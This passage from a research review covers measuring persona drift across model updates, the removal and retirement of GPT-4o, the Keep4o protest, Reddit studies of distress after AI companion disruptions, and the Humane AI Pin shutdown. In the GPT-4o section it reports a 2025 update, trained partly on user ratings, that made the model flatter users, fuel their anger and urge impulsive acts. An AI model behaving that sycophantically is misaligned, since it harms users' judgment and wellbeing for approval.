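Here x is a request and g is the type of outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. This measure would detect a companion that began to refuse romantic messages. But *RADE* acknowledges that the measure cannot detect a change in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same. PipSqueak 2 still answered, so its D could have been close to zero.

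*SPASM* (2026) measures drift in the content of a persona's answers. It asks fixed questions, such as "What motivates you at this stage of your life?", and converts each answer into a vector. Drift is the cosine distance between a later answer's vector and the original's, which is zero when the two point in the same direction. *SPASM* uses this to follow a persona through a conversation, but a provider could use it to compare an old and a new model. The questions are meant to detect changes in meaning, not wording, so they could miss a companion that gives the same account of its motives but never uses the pet name again.

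Any such comparison also has to allow for chance. In the pet-name example, two replies from the old model to the same message would differ in whether they contained a pet name 48% of the time. A reply from the old model and one from the new model would differ 56% of the time. That looks like a small change, even though the new model uses pet names two-thirds less often. Kaplan therefore begins with a "null test", which compares two samples from the same model and should show no difference. Kaplan then deliberately creates shifts, measures them, and reports how large a change could still have gone unnoticed.

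Kaplan used 30 questions for each of two traits, with each question worded six ways, and 35 harmful requests. This was enough to reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from the models' own variability, so asking more questions helped more than using a better AI judge. A single overall score would have missed the change because it was concentrated in a few traits. The experiments used two small models and tested safety behaviour, such as whether a model accepts being stopped. To test a companion, a provider would need questions about affection, humour or how it responds to bad news.

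Short tests can miss changes that appear only in long conversations. *ContextEcho* (2026) followed 23 models through a long coding session and found that drift was common but varied greatly between models. Neither a model's family nor its level of reasoning predicted it well. A new model might therefore match the old one in its first ten replies and still lose the persona sooner. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) notes that most earlier work measured drift within a single model. Its own test, the closest match to what happens to a companion, keeps an agent's stored identity and memory fixed, replaces the model and measures any change in how well the agent follows that identity.

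These methods measure only behaviour, so a provider still has to find out how large a change users will notice or mind. It could let volunteers talk to their own companion on the old and new models without knowing which is which, then ask them the questions from the De Freitas experiments. Character.AI had testers try PipSqueak 3 before release, but did not say whether the testers used characters they already knew well. De Freitas and colleagues suggest trying updates on less invested users first. That limits the harm if an update goes badly, but these users also react least, so a calm response from them says little about how long-standing subscribers will react.

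If a test shows a large shift, a provider has some ways to reduce it. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), reminders about the persona slowed drift within a conversation, especially when they addressed the particular behaviour that had slipped, but did not stop it in any condition. *Heirloom* (2026) describes a training method designed for personalised models on phones. It runs the old model on a set of prompts, stores the outputs and trains a small add-on to the new model to reproduce them. A companion company could try the same with a character's old replies, but only while it still had access to the old model.

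## What did the removal of GPT-4o show?

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for more than a year. OpenAI removed it without warning in August 2025, restored it for paying users within days of a protest, and retired it from ChatGPT six months later. Although ChatGPT is a general assistant, many protesters wrote about GPT-4o much as Soulmate's users had written about their companions. Researchers have since studied what these users wanted and whether the newer models really were less caring.

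### From release to retirement

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), it stayed the default for 451 days, longer than any other model since the original ChatGPT.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) says that OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, so the name covered several versions. An update completed on 25 April 2025 made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. During training, OpenAI scores a model's replies and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes helped to weaken the influence of the main score that had kept flattery in check.

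Some expert testers felt the updated GPT-4o was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o on 7 August 2025. Willison (2025) wrote in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was "no deprecation period at all". Accounts lost access to the older models once they received GPT-5, and conversations begun with GPT-4o opened in GPT-5. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the aim was to make the product simpler, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit*.

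The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users could choose it again, but free users could not. Three days later OpenAI gave GPT-5 a warmer default personality, with small acknowledgements such as "Good question", because users had found it too reserved.

In September the dispute shifted from whether users could choose GPT-4o to whether ChatGPT would keep using the model they chose. OpenAI announced on 2 September that it would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. On 27 September Turley confirmed that the switch could happen during a chat. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked, according to an October entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Release Notes*. A subscriber who had chosen GPT-4o could therefore get replies from another model without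 realising it.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that feedback from GPT-4o's users had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had better personalities and new controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI did not give the total number of users, but 0.1% of the 700 million weekly users Willison reported for August 2025 would be 700,000 people. Free users could not choose GPT-4o, so the share among people who could must have been higher.

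The replacement soon changed too. Three days before the retirement, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant "more measured and grounded in tone", according to its *Model Release Notes*. By March, OpenAI was moving old GPT-4o conversations to GPT-5.3 Instant, and on 5 May GPT-5.5 Instant became the default. Someone who got used to the new model in February might have had to adjust twice more within three months.

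### What OpenAI said about notice

After an update made ChatGPT flatter users, OpenAI promised to announce changes to ChatGPT's models, "whether 'subtle' or not". Three months later, it removed GPT-4o on the same day it announced the removal. That day it also gave users of ChatGPT's older voice mode 30 days' warning, so it evidently understood why users need notice.

Altman made a more specific promise on 12 August: "If we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice." VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported this as a pledge. OpenAI's release notes for that day recorded the model's return but left out the promise. In an interview, *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*, Turley also committed to telling people "when and how" OpenAI would retire a model, as the company already did for API and enterprise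 customers.

OpenAI never defined "plenty". The table compares the notice OpenAI gave for GPT-4o and for other parts of ChatGPT, using the dates in its release notes.

| What OpenAI withdrew from ChatGPT | Date of announcement | Planned end | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10 April 2025 | 30 April 2025 | 20 days |
| GPT-4o, first removal | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | None |
| Standard Voice Mode | 7 August 2025 | 30 days later | 30 days, later extended |
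| GPT-4o, final retirement | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |

OpenAI gave a date in advance, as Turley had said it would, but 15 days' notice is hard to describe as plenty when GPT-4 got 20 without such a promise. Organisations had seven weeks longer than individual subscribers, though only inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task. Business, enterprise and education customers could use GPT-4o there until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a similar arrangement for later changes, in which these customers can switch on certain older models for a limited period.

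The January announcement said that nothing would change in the API "at this time", which might have reassured users who planned to reach GPT-4o through another app. However, Wu notes that on 17 February OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest, the API model that had followed the version in ChatGPT. The newest fixed version of GPT-4o still on offer in August 2026 dated from November 2024, before any of the 2025 updates. Other apps could therefore offer a version of GPT-4o, but not necessarily the one that people had been talking to.

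### Who protested and what they asked for

The protesters gathered on X under the hashtag #keep4o, which gave the Keep4o movement its name. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* distinguishes people whose workflows broke from people who felt the loss of a persona they had grown fond of.

Lai measured how common each complaint was in 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag, from 381 accounts, between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and developed ten codes, then applied them to the whole set. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o and 13% expressed practical dependence on it. Both figures include the 6% that expressed both, so about a third of the posts expressed at least one. The rest included slogans and other short messages that gave neither reason.

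Some users depended heavily on GPT-4o for practical reasons. One, who used it as a partner in a creative business, called its sudden loss "a huge blow to business". Others had spent a long time learning how to get the results they wanted from it and had to start again.

Some of the attached users had named the model and believed that character could exist only on GPT-4o. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. Lai found few accounts of people moving a companion to another service, and suggests that this belief is one reason they protested instead. Users who held it would have needed OpenAI to restore the model.

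Lai also tested whether the loss of choice turned private complaints into demands for rights. Of the posts that mentioned losing a choice, 28% used the language of rights, consent or fair process, compared with 15% of other posts. They were not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. Among the 31 posts with the most coercive wording, such as "forced", the share with rights language was 52%, which Lai treats as suggestive because the group is small. The two measures are also close in meaning, since complaining of being forced is close to making an argument about consent. The result is better evidence of how people framed their complaints than of what caused the protest.

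The reaction varied by language. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) analysed 150 posts from 8 and 9 August, more than 90% of them from X. Emotional attachment was the main subject of 58 of the 74 Japanese posts (78%) and 29 of the 76 English ones (38%). English-speaking users more often joked, insulted OpenAI or criticised how it ran the platform.

Naito attributes the gap to culture, arguing that Japanese users tend to see themselves more in terms of their relationships, but the study did not measure this. The people who post about ChatGPT in Japanese may also differ in other ways from those who post in English, and Naito did not adjust for that. Naito and GPT-5 coded the posts independently and disagreed on 27 of them, often because of sarcasm in English or an ambiguous emotional tone in Japanese. However, a few miscoded posts could not explain a gap of 40 percentage points.

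Wu followed the movement for much longer, from August 2025 to March 2026, and collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages. They came from 6,270 accounts, an average of almost ten posts each. A language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted them using categories that Wu had written. Of the 57,419 posts clear enough to sort, 27,560 made an explicit demand. The most common were:

- accountability, such as explaining major changes and responding to users' concerns (46% of posts with a demand)
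- restoring or keeping access to GPT-4o (42%)
- ending interventions in how the model behaved, including the routing of conversations (21%)
- more control for users over which model they talk to (20%)
- an end to portrayals of GPT-4o's users as addicted or deluded (13%)
- respect for the rights and welfare of people or AI, including recognition of long-term relationships between them (12%)
- fair transitions, with reasonable notice and adequate replacements (12%)

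A post could make more than one demand. Only 3.5% asked for long-term preservation or a way to run the model independently, and 1% asked for compensation or another specific remedy. Posts that made only other demands outnumbered those that asked for GPT-4o, so restoring access would not have met every complaint.

Wu also found that, of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for wanting to keep GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or the continuity of a relationship, 31% the style or quality of its replies, and 28% the lack of an equivalent alternative. Only about 2% of all the posts that Wu could sort were practical discussions of where to go next.

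Wu's figures on demands are less reliable than the size of the collection suggests. By the time of the paper, Wu had checked the coding of reasons but not of demands. The check used five language models and one human on 200 posts, and the human's agreement with the majority of the models was moderate to good for the main categories. The broad pattern of demands is probably right, but small differences between categories may not be.

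Posting peaked around the retirement in February 2026, although OpenAI had given two weeks' notice, compared with none in August. This suggests that the warning did little to reconcile the most committed users to the loss. It does not show that notice made people angrier, because the movement had also had six months to organise and this removal was final.

Like the Soulmate study, these studies describe only people who chose to speak up, and even Wu's 6,270 accounts are a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. Turley said use of ChatGPT had risen since GPT-5 came out, which is consistent with a small group being very upset while most people kept using it.

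### Did the newer models lose their empathy?

Many protesters described the newer models as cold, robotic or lacking in empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this claim by comparing GPT-4o with two other OpenAI models: o4-mini, a small reasoning model, and GPT-5-mini, a small model in the GPT-5 family.

A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scenarios, eight about mental health and six about companionship. They included a recent bereavement, panic attacks, a romantic approach to the AI and a teenager looking for an AI friend. Each scenario had ten scripted user messages, which became more intense, asked for advice, tested how the model handled attachment and then moved towards a resolution. The researchers ran each scenario five times on each of the three models, producing 2,100 replies. A language model scored every reply on six measures, taking the earlier conversation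 into account. The table gives average scores out of 10 for the three most relevant measures.

| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | Statistical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy: recognising and validating the user's feelings | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | No significant difference (p = 0.115) |
| Crisis detection: noticing danger and responding to it | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | Significant (p = 0.001) |
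| Advice safety: avoiding harmful advice or advice best left to a professional | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | Significant (p < 0.001) |

In the mental-health scenarios taken alone, the newer models scored slightly higher on empathy than GPT-4o (p = 0.023), so by this measure they had not lost empathy.

The averages for crisis detection hide some serious failures. In one scenario, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm was in acute distress. GPT-4o averaged only 3.6 for its second and third replies and missed the crisis in two of the five runs. GPT-5-mini never averaged below 7.8 in that conversation. GPT-4o scored higher for advice safety, however, with 9.68 to GPT-5-mini's 7.64 when a user described panic attacks.

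Keeman and Keeman offer two explanations for why people still felt a loss. The first is that GPT-4o's performance varied more, so users may have remembered its best moments. The second is that its habit of referring people to a doctor may have felt like care. They did not test either idea on users. The first also does not fit well with their results, because o4-mini's empathy scores varied more than GPT-4o's and there was no movement to save it. They reply that few ordinary users had long conversations with o4-mini.

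The comparison has several weaknesses. The automated judge, EmpathyC, is a product of Keido Labs, which Michael Keeman founded, and nobody had yet validated its scores against the ratings of human experts. Such judges can respond to surface wording. The paper cites research in which apologetic language changed an AI judge's safety preferences by up to 98%. A judge that gives high scores to standard expressions of sympathy could easily score a reply that only sounds caring as highly as one that suits a particular person. All three models also had a median empathy score of 9, which left little room for one to score higher than the others.

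Another problem is that Keeman and Keeman used a short system prompt to see how the models behave by default, but it told every model to "be warm". This could have hidden the difference users complained about, since a model that is reserved by default may become warm when told to. The prompt also contained no memories, personal instructions or shared history, all of which affect how a companion comes across.

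The researchers also tested somewhat different models from the ones the protesters were comparing. They used GPT-5-mini, which is smaller than both the full GPT-5, which OpenAI made the default in August 2025, and GPT-5.2, which accounted for most use by January 2026. They reached GPT-4o through the API, where the fixed versions were older than the updates that ChatGPT users received in 2025.

The study is therefore reasonable evidence that the newer models could still recognise and acknowledge feelings, but it does not show that users imagined the change. A model can understand that someone is upset and still reply in a way the person finds cold. Users often complained about GPT-5's manner, and OpenAI accepted that complaint when it made GPT-5 warmer a week after launch. The crisis detection results matter more for the wider dispute, because they suggest that the model people found most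 caring was also more likely to miss that someone was in danger.

### Broken reliance or a hazardous model?

Users who objected to the removal argue that OpenAI encouraged them to rely on GPT-4o and then left them to deal with the consequences. OpenAI had made the model the default, added memory features that drew on past conversations, and charged many of them a subscription. People adapted their work and private lives to GPT-4o, and not all of those adaptations carried over to GPT-5.

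Some users say they had written assurances that GPT-4o would stay. In *Timeline of events regarding the removal and brief return of GPT-4o*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that customer support confirmed on 22 June 2025 that no existing models would be removed when GPT-5 arrived. Another post, *OpenAI is taking GPT-4o away from me despite promising they wouldn't*, describes a similar assurance from the same month. These are users' accounts, and a message from customer support is weaker evidence of company policy than a public announcement.

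The argument from reliance is much stronger for the first removal than for the second. Before August 2025, users had little reason to expect GPT-4o to disappear overnight. When Altman restored GPT-4o, he said OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to support it. From then on, subscribers knew it might not last, but they could still reasonably expect the "plenty of notice" he had promised.

The opposing argument is that a model that makes people this dependent is itself a hazard. Shortly before GPT-5's release, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency", in a statement that Willison quotes. Later that month it listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements. The April 2025 update had already shown that users can give good ratings to a version that is bad for them, so on this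 view the strength of the protest does not prove that the model was good for the protesters.

Attachment can also make a dangerous model harder to fix. Naito argues that once users regard a model as a companion, they experience even a safety update as the removal of someone close to them. A provider then has a strong commercial reason to leave the model unchanged, and more people become attached the longer it waits.

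This argument also has gaps. Deep attachment alone is not evidence of harm, and some of the people in Lai's study credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety or depression. Neither their accounts nor the protest posts can establish whether it helped or harmed them. OpenAI's conduct does not fit the argument well either. When it announced the model's retirement, it cited low use and better successors and did not mention any danger from GPT-4o. It also sold access to the model for another six months, which is hard to explain if it thought GPT-4o was too hazardous to keep.

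The tone of some public statements made the dispute worse. On 6 November 2025 an OpenAI employee known as roon wrote on X, "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon." The post was later deleted, but Wu reproduces it as background to users' distrust. The dispute also overlapped with new lawsuits over suicides, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz discussed together with the fate of GPT-4o that same month in a post that Wu cites.

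A model can put a person at risk, and losing it suddenly can hurt the same person. Casey Fiesler, a professor whom Willison quotes, agreed that ChatGPT should be much more careful with life advice, but pointed out that losing such advice without warning could hurt someone who already relied on it. This is a reason to warn users and help them adjust when a model is changed for safety. A longer notice period only partly solves the problem, because it keeps the risky model running for the people who depend on it most. Sending only sensitive conversations to a safer model reduces that risk, but it was one of the changes that the Keep4o movement most wanted OpenAI to reverse.

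## How large is the harm, and what makes it worse?

Interviews and forum posts show that some people grieve for a lost AI companion, but not how much a disruption adds to the distress users would have expressed anyway. Do and colleagues tried to measure this by comparing what people wrote on Reddit before and after a set of disruptions. A few other studies have followed individual users. In one, people became less lonely when they gave up AI for two weeks.

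### Before and after on Reddit

Nineteen of the 30 disruptions had a clear start date and enough discussion to analyse. For each, Do and colleagues gathered posts and comments from Reddit forums about the platform, from 90 days before the disruption to 14 days after. In total, they collected about 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 forums.

They ran all of this text through classifiers, programs that sort posts by their words and short phrases. Earlier researchers had trained these classifiers on forums about anxiety, stress, depression, suicide and loneliness. The daily score for each kind of distress is the share of that day's posts that the classifier flags. For grief, the researchers used a word list drawn from bereavement forums to measure how positive (valence) and how emotionally aroused (activation) the language is.

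A simple comparison of before and after could mislead, because distress might already have been rising or something else might have upset people that week. An interrupted time series extends the pattern from before an event and measures how far the following days depart from it. In simplified form:

expected level on day t = baseline + (trend × t) + background + jump + (change in slope × days since the event)

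The last two terms apply only from the day of the event. The jump is the immediate change, and the change in slope shows whether the effect then grows or fades. The background term comes from three comparison forums, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa voice assistant, which the disruptions did not directly affect. If distress rises there on the same days, part of the rise in the companion forums counts as having a shared cause.

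Do and colleagues fitted this formula to all 19 events at once. The method estimates a separate jump for each event but pulls the noisier estimates towards those of similar events.

### The average event

For an event with an average level of risk, the odds of anxious expression rose by 10.1%, of stress by 5.8% and of suicidal expression by 11.5%. Grief activation rose by 0.23 standard deviations. There was no reliable average jump in loneliness or depression.

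These percentages are changes in odds. The odds are the probability that a post is flagged divided by the probability that it isn't. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of a forum's posts contain suicidal expression before a disruption.

- Odds before: 0.02 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 0.0204
- Odds after: 0.0204 × 1.115 ≈ 0.0228
- Share after: 0.0228 ÷ 1.0228 ≈ 0.022

The share therefore rises from 2% to about 2.2%, or roughly 22 more posts in every 10,000. This changes the forum only slightly, but it would matter a great deal if even a few of those posts came from people in danger. Nobody can convert this increase into a number of people at risk, because some users write many posts and most write none.

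### Four risk factors

Do and colleagues rated every event as high or low on four risk factors, all of which a provider could judge before making a change. The table shows how high-risk events differed from low-risk ones. The percentages are differences in odds.

| Risk factor | An event is high-risk if | High-risk events, out of 30 | Difference in the immediate jump | Difference in the daily trend afterwards |
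|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relational discontinuity | It removes or seriously restricts something users relied on to keep up the relationship | 22 | Suicidal expression 45.6% higher, loneliness 35.2%, stress 12.3%, depression 9.7% | Anxiety falls by 2.5% a day, depression by 1.4%, stress by 0.9% |
| Transition-support deficit | The provider offers no practical help, such as an export tool, temporary access to the old model or a refund | 22 | Loneliness 49.2% higher, depression 7.7% | Loneliness falls by 3.8% a day, depression by 1.2%; grief activation rises |
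| Communication deficit | The provider does not adequately explain the change before it happens | 20 | None that was reliable | Depression rises by 1.4% a day |
| Population vulnerability | It directly affects an especially vulnerable group, such as children or people with a mental-health condition | 9 | None that was reliable | None that was reliable |

The 45.6% figure compares events with high and low discontinuity, so it does not mean that suicidal expression rose by 45.6% after a companion disappeared. If high discontinuity was as common among the 19 events as among all 30, the estimates imply that the odds of suicidal expression rose by about 23% where discontinuity was high and fell by about 15% where it was low. On a base rate of 2%, that is a rise to about 2.5% or a fall to 1.7%. Many complaints about an annoying update could explain the fall, because they would reduce the share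 of posts about personal distress even if the number of such posts stayed the same.

Where relational discontinuity was high, grief language became more intense but also more positive. Affectionate farewells could explain this, but the study did not test it. Where transition support was missing, grief language became more negative, and its intensity kept growing over the two weeks. This would fit the repeated attempts at repair described in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, since users without an export tool or access to the old model have little else to try.

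Most of the other effects faded. At the estimated rates, the extra loneliness in events without transition support would disappear in ten or eleven days, and the average rise in stress in about two weeks. The researchers found no reliable change in the trend for suicidal expression, so there is no good evidence that this effect faded.

### How reliable are the estimates?

The average rise in suicidal expression is uncertain, with a 95% interval that runs from a 1% fall in the odds to a 25% rise. Do and colleagues still report it because they used a different test, the false sign rate, which limits how many of the reported effects are likely to point in the wrong direction. Under this test, perhaps one of their 22 reported effects has the wrong sign. But the test gives little information about the size of the effects, and 15 of the 22 intervals include zero.

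The two largest differences are better supported because their intervals exclude zero, but those intervals are still very wide. Relational discontinuity could raise the odds of suicidal expression by 10% to 91%, and the lack of transition support could raise the odds of loneliness by 7% to 108%.

The estimates for four risk factors also rest on 19 events, so one or two unusual events could change the results considerably. Companies that offer transition support may differ in other ways, such as having enough money and staff to close a service in an orderly way. The yes-or-no ratings also hide large differences. For example, Soulmate was rated as having a low communication deficit because it gave users about a week's notice.

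The lack of a result for vulnerable groups is weak evidence that they are safe. Young children, like those who use the robot Moxie, do not usually post on Reddit, so any forum about it would mostly contain posts by adults.

Each event also has only one start date. If the researchers dated a closure from the day it took effect, users who learned of it a week earlier may have done much of their grieving by then. The formula would count that earlier grief as part of the normal pattern and understate the jump.

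Do and colleagues describe their results as changes in what communities express, not in individuals' mental health. The classifiers had been about 90% accurate in earlier tests, but a classifier that accurate can still wrongly flag many posts when what it looks for is rare. Suppose 200 posts in 10,000 are suicidal and a classifier is right 90% of the time about both suicidal and other posts. It would correctly flag 180 posts and wrongly flag 980.

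A constant error rate would not create a jump, but a change in vocabulary could. After a closure, people write that a company has "killed" their companion or they cannot face its "death". A classifier that relies on words and short phrases might count some of these posts as suicidal. This is an inference from how such classifiers work, not a finding of the study. If so, the error would be largest for events with high relational discontinuity, where users have most reason to talk about death, and it would inflate the 45.6% figure. The comparison forums could not correct for this, because people discussing films were not mourning the chatbot.

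Distress on these forums probably rises after a disruption, and probably rises more when users lose the relationship itself. The exact percentages are much less certain. A stronger study would question the same people before and after a disruption, using tested psychological scales, as Alcívar Ponce and colleagues recommend. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) develops one such scale, which measures, among other things, a person's anxiety about losing an AI or their shared memories.

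### Attachment and advance warning

How attached each user is probably matters a great deal, but the four risk factors leave it out because a provider usually cannot know it in advance. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) compares Reddit posts about Replika's removal of erotic role-play with posts about ChatGPT's move from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Both changes were unpopular, but the Replika posts contained more sadness and more signs of poor mental health. On both services, signs of poor mental health and a wish for the old version were more common among people who wrote about the chatbot as someone they were attached to.

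People can quickly become attached to an AI even if they weren't seeking attachment. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the same model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. They created these versions by adjusting the model's internal calculations.

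Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when their conversations with the AI ended. Those who used warmer versions rated their sadness about six points higher on a 100-point scale. A moderately warm AI produced more attachment than a very warm one. Sadness rose by about two points a week across all versions, mainly because of the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. Yet over the same month, they felt less and less understood by the AI.

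At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye, and 44% did. These people reported much more sadness than the rest (66 against 36 out of 100). In a separate group who had talked to the AI only once, the odds of saying goodbye were about half as high, although Kirk and colleagues had not assigned people to the two groups at random. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

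Even a brief warning may reduce the sense of loss when an interaction ends. In *No Time to Say Goodbye*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) had 26 people interact with an AI companion in an immersive setting. For some, the interaction stopped suddenly, while others were warned that it was about to end. Those who were warned felt less loss (p = 0.011), with the clearest difference in sadness. The warning accounted for about a quarter of the variation that the other factors in the analysis left unexplained (partial η² = 0.252), a large effect.

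Kim and colleagues also report that a warning reduced the sense of loss more in people who felt a strong relationship with the AI (by 1.55 standard deviations) than in others (by 0.81). But if the groups were about equal in size, each of these comparisons involved only 13 people, far too few to show that the two effects differ. The overall benefit is more credible, though estimates from such a small experiment can easily be too large.

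The Reddit data only partly support the value of notice. Do and colleagues found no difference in the immediate jump between events with good and poor communication. Only depression differed later. By the end of two weeks, its odds would be about 20% higher where communication was poor, but the interval again includes no difference. Two weeks' notice also did not prevent protests when OpenAI retired GPT-4o. The evidence for practical help is somewhat stronger than for notice alone, at least for loneliness.

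### Recovery after losing access

Some reactions last longer than the 14 days that Do and colleagues counted. After Replika's change in February 2023, the share of negative posts stayed higher for close to a month, according to *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of research on relationships with chatbots. De Freitas and colleagues collected posts only through the end of that February, so the effect may have lasted longer.

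A forum can also become calmer because upset people leave it. In *After the lights go out*, Ling and Zou (2026) studied the closure of user-built agents on Doubao, a Chinese AI service. The plan became public on 4 July 2026, and the feature closed on 15 July. Of the 692 accounts that posted about the closure on Weibo, a Chinese social network, between those dates, only 114 posted about it again in the 12 days after it took effect. The accounts that stopped posting about it had used relational language, such as farewells and talk of companionship, in an average of 35% of each account's posts, compared with 26% for the accounts that continued. Nobody knows whether the users who stopped had recovered, moved to another service or just no longer wrote about it.

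The 114 remaining accounts did not follow a single path from distress to adjustment. Ling and Zou counted how often the posts from each account mentioned responses such as saving records, moving a character or petitioning the company. After the closure, these mentions became more common in 33 accounts, became less common in 52 and did not change in 29. Users who had used more relational language before the closure were more likely to write afterward about saving conversations or rebuilding the agent. This suggests that some attached users were still trying to keep the relationship going, although the posts do not show whether they succeeded.

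The clearest evidence of a benefit comes from people who gave up AI voluntarily. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for one day or 14 days. A browser extension blocked more than 30 services, so participants could not easily switch to a rival.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. Two weeks after the experiment, when everyone could use AI again, the difference was 0.16. The 14-day group also met more people in person, and some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have got from ChatGPT. General mood and well-being did not change significantly. These effects are small. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the 14-day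 group (14%), but a reanalysis that allowed for this gave similar results.

This experiment differs from a shutdown in almost every way that seems to matter. Participants volunteered, earned up to $80 for staying away and knew they could return to ChatGPT afterwards. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and only about 3% of their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues therefore show that a typical user of a general assistant can cope well with a planned break. Someone who loses a companion of several years may react very differently. Even among these volunteers, 9% of those in the 14-day group who described their social lives reported worse or mixed interactions.

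People who rely on AI companions might also benefit in the long run from using them less. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were still heavily engaged with chatbots tended to spend less time with other people in person, which was associated with slightly lower well-being. The study cannot show which came first, because the second survey measured chatbot use and in-person contact at the same time, and unhappy people may turn to chatbots.

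By the second survey, 108 of the 439 had stopped using the chatbots. People who had used them more intensively at the start were less likely to stop, but those who used them mainly for companionship were about as likely to stop as anyone else. Zhang and colleagues did not separate people who chose to leave from people who had lost something they valued, and Character.AI changed its service several times during the study. Their results give some reason to think that leaving a companion can be good for a person, but they do not show that it helps when the company makes that decision.

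## What happens to people who rely on an assistant, agent or AI device for work or care?

People who use AI for practical purposes can lose money, records, part of their care or a tool their job depends on when it disappears, even if they don't grieve for it. The damage depends on how much time they have to prepare, what data they can take with them and whether another product can replace it. Five cases from 2024 and 2025 differ widely on all three points.

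### Devices that stop with their servers

Humane's AI Pin was a $700 wearable assistant that answered spoken questions, made calls and sent texts. Owners also paid $24 a month for a mobile connection, cloud storage and access to the AI. Humane gave each Pin its own phone number and stored the "memories" it captured in an online account.

On 18 February 2025 HP (2025) announced that it would pay $116 million for Humane's software platform, its technical staff and more than 300 patents and patent applications. HP did not take over the Pin. Owners had ten days before the Pin lost its connection to Humane's servers and Humane permanently deleted all customer data, according to the company's FAQ (quoted in Gruber, 2025). Humane encouraged owners to download their data first (Nolan, 2025). After 28 February the Pin could still show its battery level, but it could not make calls or answer questions.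 Owners could not transfer the Pin's phone number to another carrier, according to *Truly a middle finger* (2025), so anyone who had given that number to a bank or an employer had to give them a new one.

Humane offered refunds only for Pins shipped on or after 15 November 2024, and owners had to apply by 27 February. A Pin shipped on 14 November stopped working after 15 weeks, and its owner got no refund for the device. Humane also refunded subscribers for any period they had paid for beyond the shutdown, according to TechSpot (2025). PC Gamer's *The $699 'AI pin' that launched less than a year ago* adds that Humane cancelled and refunded unfilled orders, and repaid part of the price to people waiting for a replacement charging case.

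Consumer Reports' *Should Humane's Asset Sale Orphan an IoT Device?* (2025) estimates that refunding 8,000 Pins at full price would have cost $5.6 million, less than 5% of what HP paid. It argues that HP should have paid for the refunds, since the Pin was almost all of Humane's business and its leaders were joining HP. But HP had bought Humane's assets rather than the company itself, which gave it a stronger legal argument for refusing.

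Limitless made the Pendant, a wearable microphone that records and transcribes conversations. When Meta bought the company in December 2025, most owners got far better terms than Humane's customers. In *Limitless has been acquired by Meta* (2025), co-founder Dan Siroker promised to support existing Pendants until the end of 2026 and gave their owners the most generous subscription plan for free, if they accepted a new privacy policy and terms of service.

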